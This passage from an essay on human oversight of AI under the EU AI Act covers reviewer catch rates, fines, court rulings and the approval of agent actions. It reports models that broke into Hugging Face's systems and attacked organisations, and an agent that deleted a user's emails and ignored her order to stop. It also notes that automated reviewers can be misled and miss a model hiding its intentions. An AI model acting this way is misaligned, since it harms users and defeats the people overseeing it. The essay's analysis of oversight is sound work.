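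The numbers in the example are also so small that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. With 500 women and 500 men, the same two rates would be very unlikely if the process selected both groups equally often. Even then, the gap might reflect a difference in qualifications, and somebody would still have to decide whether the tool had measured those qualifications fairly.

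The employer can partly avoid the problem by planting only errors that nobody would dispute, such as a valid licence that the tool reads as missing. To test fairness, it can plant pairs of invented applications, some weeks apart, that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's sex. If the reviewer regularly accepts one application in a pair and rejects the other, something is wrong, whichever decision was right.

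### Proposals to make testing compulsory

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter argued that the law should require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. At its simplest, the test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened without human intervention. If the reviewer failed to prevent harm or made it worse, nobody should rely on the oversight, and the law should be able to limit or even prohibit it.

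Writing in The Parliament Magazine, Walter proposed making randomised controlled trials part of the official compliance assessment. If a trial showed that human oversight could not prevent an application's biases, he argued, the system should not go into use in its current form. For a tool that makes many serious errors, this seems a better rule than removing the reviewer. Removing the reviewer makes sense only if the tool is good enough to work alone.

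The final Act adopted neither version. Article 9 makes the provider test its system against metrics set in advance, but no article expressly requires anyone to measure a catch rate. EU standards bodies could still include such a requirement in their unfinished standard on human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. A checklist would be cheaper, but an employer could complete it without knowing whether its reviewer catches 20 or 80 per cent of the errors.

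The burden of testing depends on the employer. If each test file takes 20 minutes to prepare and 10 to review, 20 files a month take 10 hours. That is about 6 per cent of the 167 hours needed to review all 1,000 applications properly, but half the time of an employer that allows only 20 hours. A small company with 30 applicants a month could not run the test, because the test files would soon outnumber the real ones.

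The software company can collect results faster by pooling them across customers. If 10 customers each planted 10 errors a month, it would have 100 results after the first month. The pooled figure would describe the average reviewer across those customers, and an individual employer's reviewers might do much better or worse. Still, a buyer could reasonably ask for that figure, along with the false override rate and the time the reviewers had for each file.

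## How regulators and courts have judged human checks

An employer may have to defend its human check before a regulator or a court. Existing decisions rest on older law, mainly the GDPR and the professional rules for lawyers. They show fairly well what kind of evidence convinces a judge.

### Who can enforce what

Supervisors and maximum fines vary by duty. The table gives the maximum for a large company, which is the higher of the two amounts.

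| Duty | Supervisor | Maximum fine | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy (Article 4) | National market surveillance authority | None in the AI Act, but national law may add one | Since August 2026 |
| Provider's duties for high-risk systems (Article 16) | National market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Deployer's duties for high-risk systems (Article 26) | National market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
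| General-purpose AI models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% | Since August 2026 |
| Automated decisions (Article 22 of the GDPR) | Data protection authority | €20 million or 4% | Since 2018 |

Article 99 of the AI Act, in the amended version reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lists the provisions whose breach can lead to a fine, and Article 4, the AI literacy duty, is not among them. Cabral noticed the same gap in the original text and wondered whether authorities would prioritize a duty left off the list. But Article 99(1) also requires member states to set penalties, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures, for "any infringement" of the Act. A country can therefore add its own fine for breaches of Article 4.

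Germany's law implementing the AI Act, published in July 2026 in the Bundesgesetzblatt as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, sets national fines of up to €50,000 for a short list of breaches, such as withholding documents from an authority or failing to explain a high-risk decision to the person it affects. Literacy is not on the list, so a German employer that trains nobody risks no fine for that alone. The law also rules out fines against public bodies, so a job centre with an untrained reviewer would not face one even under Article 26.

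The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) became Germany's main market surveillance authority and central complaints office on 29 July. It would supervise the hiring tool, while the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI used directly in regulated financial business. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance, but the article does not guarantee a rejected applicant a ruling on their own case.

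Other countries have been slow. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March, seven months after the deadline. A month later, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found that, among the countries it surveyed, only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in force. A Dutch draft law would make the financial markets authority (AFM) responsible for AI literacy at the financial institutions it already supervises, according to the AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie*.

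By early December 2026, no Dutch, German, Italian or Spanish authority appeared to have published an enforcement action over literacy. These authorities were new and had had only four months, so the lack of published actions doesn't show that companies are complying. Authorities may also never bring many cases on literacy alone. The Commission's 2025 answers on the duty considered a penalty more likely if a lack of training was proven to have caused an incident. A commissioner of the Irish regulator said publicly that literacy would not be enforced as a standalone matter, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission’s AI literacy Q&As*. Poor training may therefore matter mostly as evidence when something else has gone wrong.

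From December 2027, the software company that provides the hiring tool and the employer that uses it will face the same maximum fine. The software company could be fined for selling a tool that people cannot effectively oversee, and the employer for assigning an incompetent reviewer. Their actual limits may differ greatly, because a small or medium-sized company pays at most the lower of the two amounts. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while a software company with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000.

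The authority must also consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was negligent or intentional, and which technical and organisational measures the company had taken. An employer that found its reviewers caught 20 per cent of errors and then improved its review would have a good defence. If it did nothing, the test would be evidence against it. A cautious legal department therefore has some reason not to test at all, although an authority could also treat a failure to test as negligence.

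### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The best-known rulings on human checks came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023. Drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, with support from a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

In one of the cases, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that the closures were not automated decisions, because specialists on its risk team in Kraków had investigated the flags and at least two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

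The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had said little about the employees' qualifications, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The court treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22 and ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them. Six months later, the district court held that Uber had still not explained enough and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

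The two courts disagreed over what Uber had to prove, and the second wanted evidence of what the reviewers had actually done. Uber lost even though it had a rule requiring two people to agree, which looks like a strong safeguard on paper. This should worry an employer whose only evidence is a procedure.

The court did not find that Uber's accusations were false. Nobody measured how many of the software's mistakes Uber's reviewers caught.

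In the related cases, the court also treated some of the companies' other systems as automated decision-making, including Ola's fraud scores and the earnings profiles it used when allocating rides. No one checked these individually. A company that makes thousands of allocations an hour could hardly have someone check each one, so it may be unable to meet a requirement for a real human decision without changing the system.

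### Foodinho in Italy

Foodinho is the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 over how it managed about 19,000 riders. Its system gave each rider an "excellence" score based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Riders with high scores could book shifts first, so those with low scores could lose work.

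The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly told riders how the system worked and gave them no adequate way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. It also objected that Foodinho did not ensure that the scores were accurate and fair. Both safeguards mattered because access to a person would not have fixed a score built on prejudiced customer ratings, and riders would still have needed a way to challenge mistakes even if the scores had been better.

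In November 2024 the Garante fined the company another €5 million, this time over its treatment of more than 35,000 riders. It opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence and the company sent him an automated message that it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The Garante again found breaches of the rules on automated decisions, including in how the company allocated orders and blocked accounts.

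Even an untrained person who had looked at that rider's file would presumably have caught the error and stopped the message, but the company had not arranged for anyone to look.

### An Austrian job service and a Welsh police force

Austria's public employment service developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and put each person in one of three groups, which affected the help they would get. Counsellors could change a person's group. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because a counsellor made the final decision.

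In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment. It applied the reasoning of the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of two weeks earlier and held that calculating the chances could itself be an automated decision if the result largely determined the group. The counsellors' right to change the result did not settle the matter, so the court sent the case back to establish how much they relied on the calculation.

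In an English case, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to compare passers-by in Cardiff with a list of wanted people. He argued that the force had not properly considered whether the software discriminated by race or sex. The force replied, in part, that officers checked every match before anyone acted on it.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the force on this point in August 2020. It accepted that the check was an important safeguard but held that the check did not satisfy the force's legal duty to consider discrimination, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The force had never verified that the software was free of bias, and the manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose the training data. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but found that the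 force should still have investigated.

The ruling in *Bridges* was based on a British equality duty that binds public bodies, so it does not apply to a private employer in the EU. Its reasoning does, however, resemble the order of measures in Article 9 of the AI Act.

### What makes a check count

Regulators had described the main requirements before most of these cases. In guidelines that have applied since 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, required human involvement in automated decisions to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the person routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision still falls under Article 22.

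The British Information Commissioner's Office says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation and consider factors that the system did not. In 2025 the United Kingdom put a similar test into statute, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority consulted on a guide to meaningful human intervention in the same year. The guide also covers reviewers' working conditions, such as time pressure and screen design.

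Together, the cases and the guidance suggest what an employer should be able to show:

| Feature of the check | How it came up | Evidence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | EU guidelines require power to change the decision | A written right to override without approval, and examples of its use |
| Competence | Uber said little about its reviewers' qualifications | Results of tests on foreign certificates |
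| Information | Uber's reviewers did not interview the drivers | A log of documents opened, and calls to applicants in doubtful cases |
| Time | The Dutch guide treats time pressure as a risk | Hours available and files reviewed each month |
| Influence | The Austrian court asked how far the calculation determined the result | Decisions on the same files with and without the recommendation |

The evidence on review time is the weakest. None of these rulings set a minimum time per case, and it would be hard to choose one that suited both a parking permit and a cancer diagnosis. Still, a reviewer with 1.2 minutes per application would struggle to show that they had considered all the relevant data.

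A check can also have all five features and still miss many errors, as the clinicians who read knee scans did. An employer should therefore keep its legal evidence separate from its estimate of the share of errors the check catches.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers sometimes cite them. These incidents are an unusually good test of relying on professional competence alone, because training and accountability should be at least as likely to stop AI errors here as anywhere else. A lawyer has years of training, signs the document personally and can lose their career over a false statement to a court. Lawyers can also check within a minute whether a case exists by searching a legal database.

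In the first widely reported case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. They had submitted a brief containing cases invented by ChatGPT and stood by them after the other side could not find them.

In the leading English ruling, *Ayinde* (June 2025), the Divisional Court dealt with two incidents together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The court thought she had either included false citations deliberately or used AI without checking its output. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in an £89 million claim against a bank did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

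The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before relying on it. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, much as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court can respond with a reprimand, an order to pay costs, a referral to the professional regulator or, in the worst cases, proceedings for contempt. It referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt, but decided not to start proceedings.

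The court also noted that lawyers already had plenty of guidance about AI and that guidance alone was not enough. It wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure lawyers complied. This is close to the AI Act's distinction between general knowledge, covered by Article 4, and working arrangements, covered by Article 26.

A written policy may do little to keep AI errors out of court, as an American case shows. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a partner at a large firm added false citations from ChatGPT to court filings without checking them, although the firm had warned its lawyers about this. The judge disqualified three lawyers from the case because she considered fines too weak a deterrent. She found that the firm had acted reasonably and did not punish it, which might reassure other employers.

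A second reader may miss the errors too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. It refused to award the opposing lawyers their costs for dealing with the brief because they had not told the court about the fabrications. They had missed the invented quotations, though they had good reason to look for mistakes in the other side's brief.

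Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Its cumulative total grew from roughly 120 cases in May 2025 to more than 700 by the end of that year.

Warnings and punishments have not stopped the problem, but the increase does not show that lawyers are checking less carefully, because far more of them now use AI. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 100 of them with invented cases, and 1 million the next year, 600 with invented cases. The number of bad filings would have risen sixfold, while their share fell from 0.1 to 0.06 per cent.

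The count has other problems as a measure of professional competence. Many of the people in the database represented themselves and had no legal training. Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious, so they probably find a larger share of the invented citations than they did in 2023. Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers remove before filing, so a catch rate can't be calculated. The database is good evidence that trained and accountable people sometimes skip an easy check, but not of how often they do.

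### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major enforcement of the AI Act against AI companies may concern model safety rather than staff competence. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

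The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

The Commission's powers here apply to the model and its provider. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn. It can take these steps regardless of whether an employee should have noticed that something was wrong.

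The Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question when it reported the inquiry in October. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the Act covers this. The companies' best argument is the plain wording of the exclusion. The Commission's position would be stronger if the models involved were already on the market, or closely related to ones that were.

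The contrast with literacy arises partly because the Commission is not responsible for enforcing literacy duties, and the national authorities that are responsible are still setting themselves up. Agents that hack other companies are also a much more urgent problem than a missing training course.

### Whether a failed check protects the provider

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

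Suppose a defect causes a hospital's AI tool to miss a ruptured ligament, the radiologist accepts the result, and the patient suffers lasting damage. Under Article 13(1) of the directive, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the radiologist, because a third party's act or omission is no defence if a defect also caused the harm. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for the outcome.

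An exception applies if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was also at fault. A self-employed builder who ignores a warning from an AI-controlled machine and injures himself might receive less compensation, or none.

The manufacturer can also deny that the tool was defective, for example by arguing that it was safe when used with the review described in its instructions. This argument has some merit if the instructions were realistic. But a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and Article 14 of the AI Act refers to people's tendency to over-rely on high-risk systems. The manufacturer would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an inattentive reviewer.

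Breaching the AI Act could weaken a provider's position under the directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, a missing override function could probably trigger this presumption, though the manufacturer could rebut it.

The directive will be of little use to a rejected welder. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a lost job or discrimination as such. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

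The welder would therefore have to rely mainly on discrimination law and the GDPR, and would usually claim against the employer. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the software company and the employer can each be fined for their own breaches, and neither can excuse its breach by blaming the other. But in a claim for compensation over a hiring decision, the employer may have to pay for an error caused by the tool's design. Before it signs the purchase contract, it should ask the software company to cover that cost.

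## Choosing between a better reviewer and a better system

A contract can shift the cost of the hiring tool's errors to the software company, but it doesn't prevent those errors. An employer that wants fewer errors can spend money on a better reviewer or a better tool. Lawmakers have much the same choice when they decide whether to require more of people or of systems.

### What each investment buys

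In the illustrative month of 1,000 applications, 105 decisions are wrong when the reviewer has a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 5 per cent. If training raised the catch rate to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, 85 would be wrong. If the software company instead halved the tool's error rate, an average of 77.5 would be wrong with the reviewer's original rates, and 50 with no reviewer.

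The formula for wrong decisions also gives the value of a smaller improvement:

| Improvement of one percentage point in | Wrong decisions avoided per month |
|---|---|
| The catch rate | 1 |
| The tool's error rate | 5.5 |
| The false override rate | 9 |

Raising the catch rate by 20 points therefore has about the same effect as cutting the tool's error rate from 10 to 6.4 per cent. An employer could use this to compare a trainer's quote with a software company's. It should be sceptical if the trainer promises a 20-point gain, because none of the training experiments described earlier found one that large.

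Reducing the reviewer's wrong overrides may be a cheaper option. If the reviewer wrongly changed 2 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 5 per cent, the employer would avoid 27 wrong decisions a month (last row), almost as many as it would by halving the tool's error rate. Requiring a specific reason for each override might achieve this, though it would probably also prevent some good corrections.

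Improving the tool also benefits every customer. With 10 customers like this employer, halving the error rate would prevent 275 wrong decisions a month. Each customer has to train its own reviewers, and train a replacement whenever one leaves. But the employer can't rewrite the software. It can ask for a fix, buy another tool or stop using this one for certain applicants. If none of these is practical, a better reviewer may be the only improvement available.

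Money should go to fixing the system first when an error is frequent, its cause is known and a fix is feasible. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to follow the same order. The case for spending on the reviewer is stronger when errors are rare and serious, or unforeseen.

### Serious errors, unforeseen errors and the wish for a human decision

The totals above count a lost job and a wasted interview as equally bad. In the earlier case of 300 qualified applicants, the present tool makes 80 wrongful rejections and 20 wrongful invitations. Suppose the improved tool makes 50 wrongful rejections and no wrongful invitations.

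| Arrangement | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful invitations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tool, present reviewer | 59 | 46 | 105 |
| Present tool, catch rate of 60% | 43 | 42 | 85 |
| Improved tool, present reviewer | 42.5 | 35 | 77.5 |
| Improved tool, no reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The improved tool alone makes by far the fewest errors in total, but it rejects more qualified people than the old tool with a better reviewer. Adding the present reviewer to the improved tool is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a wrongful invitation. Many welders would put the figure higher. This supports keeping the reviewer but gives little reason to leave the tool as it is, because the improved tool with the present reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the old tool with the better reviewer.

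A fix also helps only with errors that somebody has found. If a country introduces a new welding licence, the tool may reject everyone who holds it until the software company notices. A reviewer who knows the trade might see the problem on the first day. This advantage is hard to estimate, since a catch rate measured with known errors doesn't show how people respond to new ones.

Some applicants will also want a person to decide, even if that person is less accurate than the tool. An employer could let rejected applicants ask for a fresh decision by a recruiter who has not seen the tool's recommendation. If 40 of the roughly 760 rejected applicants asked, and each case took 30 minutes, recruiters would spend 20 hours a month on these requests. However, applicants who did not know about the offer would not benefit, and Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the automated rejections.

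### When a human check can stand in for a better system

A human check can compensate for a fault in a system if the reviewer can see the error and has independent information, enough time and the authority to act. The organisation should also be able to undo a mistake, and it has to measure the reviewer's performance to know whether the arrangement works. These conditions don't excuse a provider from making a feasible fix, but they help an employer judge what to expect from human review when there isn't one.

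An error can be invisible even when the reviewer sees the whole request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI assistant to send an auditor "summary totals only". The assistant copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

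Eighty volunteers judged such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden actions with a conventional prompt, but 24.2 per cent with a screen that quoted the original instruction, showed where the file came from and stated the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information better seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure.

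Participants with the better screen also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2 per cent compared with 8.3 per cent, so the ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate stayed at about 5.4. Making an error visible does not by itself make a reviewer better at telling forbidden requests from legitimate ones. If only 10 per cent of requests were forbidden, the better screen would stop about 31 more forbidden requests per 1,000 requests and block about 53 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if a leak of confidential data is at least twice as bad as a delayed email.

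Independent information lets a reviewer notice when the system's output is wrong. The American child-welfare staff who overruled many faulty risk scores could also consider the allegations themselves. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lacked such information in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

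The clinicians who read knee scans had time, because reading scans was their only task in the experiment. People who review an online company's decisions to ban accounts may have much less. Ben Green, a public policy scholar, told the Financial Times that such reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

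Authority has to work in practice as well as on paper. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, and in 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that a partly automated system had removed from Facebook. By contrast, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to.

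The mistake in the Facebook case was also mostly reversible. Programmers have an even better remedy in version control, which lets them restore earlier versions of a file. Police officers have no equivalent for a wrongful arrest. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours, which dropping the case could not undo.

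Airports measure performance with their projected images of weapons, whereas the Amsterdam ruling mentions no comparable figures for Uber's fraud reviewers.

The hiring tool's reviewer could plausibly meet all these conditions for foreign certificates if given the scanned documents, 10 minutes per file and a monthly test, and if the rejection letters go out a few days later. If the reviewer has 1.2 minutes per application and no test, the employer can't reasonably treat the reviewer as a replacement for better software.

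### The case against relying on human oversight

Green set out the best-known objection in 2022, after examining 41 policy documents on how governments should oversee algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argued that most evidence showed people could not provide the protection these policies promised. The policies could therefore do harm by making flawed tools seem safe enough to use and by moving responsibility from the officials who chose a tool to the staff who operated it.

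His alternative would make a public agency justify a tool before using it. The agency would have to show that any algorithm suits the decision, that this one is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. It would test the proposed oversight in experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the tool.

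The older approach, keeping a "human in the loop", is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase with greenwashing because it can make a system sound safe without specifying what the human does.

Green's proposal is more convincing than the broadest version of his criticism. Reviewers sometimes do well, as with the knee scans and the child-welfare scores, and he called the possible improvement an open empirical question. That is a good reason to require a test. The test would be expensive for a small public body, but several agencies with the same tool and similar staff could share one.

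Wilson and colleagues go further and suggest that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes, because people and AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger partner. That does not follow, because their joint results can improve with a better model and still be worse than the AI's alone. If the software company halves the hiring tool's error rate, the reviewer adds 27.5 wrong decisions a month instead of 5, but the total still falls from 105 to 77.5.

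### Who takes the blame

Elish compares the human operator to the crumple zone of a car, the part designed to absorb the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. At Three Mile Island, press coverage focused on operator error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

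Her other cases include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, but punishing her did not improve the software.

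A few prominent accidents can't show how often the wrong person is blamed, but Elish's account identifies a real danger in rules that require more of people, since a company that can blame its reviewer has less reason to improve the tool. The AI Act limits this danger somewhat by placing the duty to assign competent overseers on the deployer as an organisation, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer afterwards.

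Defenders of human oversight see the same allocation of responsibility as an advantage. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that an AI system cannot be held liable, so a human overseer helps to make somebody answerable for an unfair result. Whether this improves anything depends on who that person is. A reviewer with 20 hours for 1,000 applications can do little to reduce the error rate, but the manager who set the 20 hours could, so it would make more sense to hold the manager to account.

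### Human context and checks on the overseers

Corrêa and colleagues also defend oversight as a way to correct errors and bring empathy into a decision. They imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student cares for younger siblings, which an automated assessment would never have been told. Others appeal to human dignity and argue that a person whose life depends on a decision should be more than a file for a machine to process.

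These are good arguments for some kinds of human involvement. The teacher helps because she talks to the student, and a reviewer who sees only a score and a CV summary would learn nothing about the siblings. An employer that cares about context should have its reviewer phone applicants when the decision is in doubt. Signing a rejection without reading it does little for the applicant's dignity. Giving reviewers discretion can also let in prejudice, as it did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

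Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. Among other gaps, it has no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long human oversight should last.

In 2024, Johann Laux proposed filling some of the gaps by building distrust into the institutions around the overseer, as democracies do with elections and courts. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as the hiring tool's reviewer, from people who can correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals body. Either group may lack competence or have bad incentives. His six principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited institutional powers, accountability through courts and appeals, and transparency.

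An employer could apply several of these principles by publishing its test results, changing its outside auditor every few years and letting applicants appeal to someone other than the original reviewer. Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. A new auditor has fewer ties to the company but knows less about the system. He wrote mainly about public bodies, and a small employer may not have the staff for an independent appeal.

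Collective decisions can substantially reduce errors, but they take more of the reviewers' time. Laux considers two people too few to gain much from combining their judgements, and suggests a third. If three reviewers like the one in the example voted independently on every recommendation, a majority would catch about 35 per cent of the errors but wrongly change only 0.7 per cent of the correct recommendations. The employer would make about 71 wrong decisions instead of 105. At 10 minutes per file, this would take 500 hours of work a month and still leave more errors than the improved tool alone.

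### What heavy design rules cost

Stricter rules for systems have drawbacks too, which is one reason to take Raposo's criticism of the AI Act seriously. A rule that delays a better product prolongs the errors of the old one. If testing and paperwork kept the improved hiring tool off the market for a year, each employer with the present tool and reviewer would make about 330 more wrong decisions.

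That is a serious objection to requirements that add delay without making the tool more accurate. It is weaker against a requirement to test the tool on foreign certificates, because without the test the software company might never have discovered the fault. The cost per customer is highest for a provider with few customers, so a lawmaker could reduce the burden by offering shared test data or simpler paperwork. Moving the work to the reviewer would save the provider money, but every employer would then pay for it each month.

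### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents make the choice more urgent because they carry out tasks through long series of actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many need a person's approval before a risky step, and a busy agent may need it hundreds of times in a session.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported that they accepted 93 per cent. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often.

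Most of the commands are harmless, so a test with a planted error is more informative than the approval rate. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

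The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session, which also fits other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. Some users had approved everything in advance, and others saw a command that did not show what it would do to their files.

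People do better when they have fewer decisions to make. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action blocked at least as many of the seven as an automated reviewer did. A third group set standing rules in advance, and the share they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than with approval of each action. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and then said yes when the agent asked. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

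Some developers now use a second AI system for routine approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI does this because constant prompts make long tasks impractical and push users towards switching the protection off. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. In four of those seven, the agent found a safer route, so a person had to decide only three times instead of 720.

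Automated reviewers also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous, a check with those rates would stop 83 of them and block about 400 harmless actions. Blocking that many harmless actions is acceptable only because a wrongly blocked agent can usually try something else, while a deleted database may be lost permanently. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead their reviewer, and they warn that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

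It therefore seems sensible to reserve human attention for a few important decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they evidently consider a plan before approving it. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* usefully suggests that a permission prompt should show whether the user can undo the action.

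If the employer let an agent run its recruitment, from reading applications to sending letters, the reviewer could approve the selection criteria at the start and then examine the difficult files. The agent could hold all rejection letters for two days, so that the reviewer could stop them after noticing that the agent had rejected every applicant with a Turkish certificate. An automated check could also look for such patterns, but because the system would be high-risk, Article 14 would still require that people can oversee it effectively.
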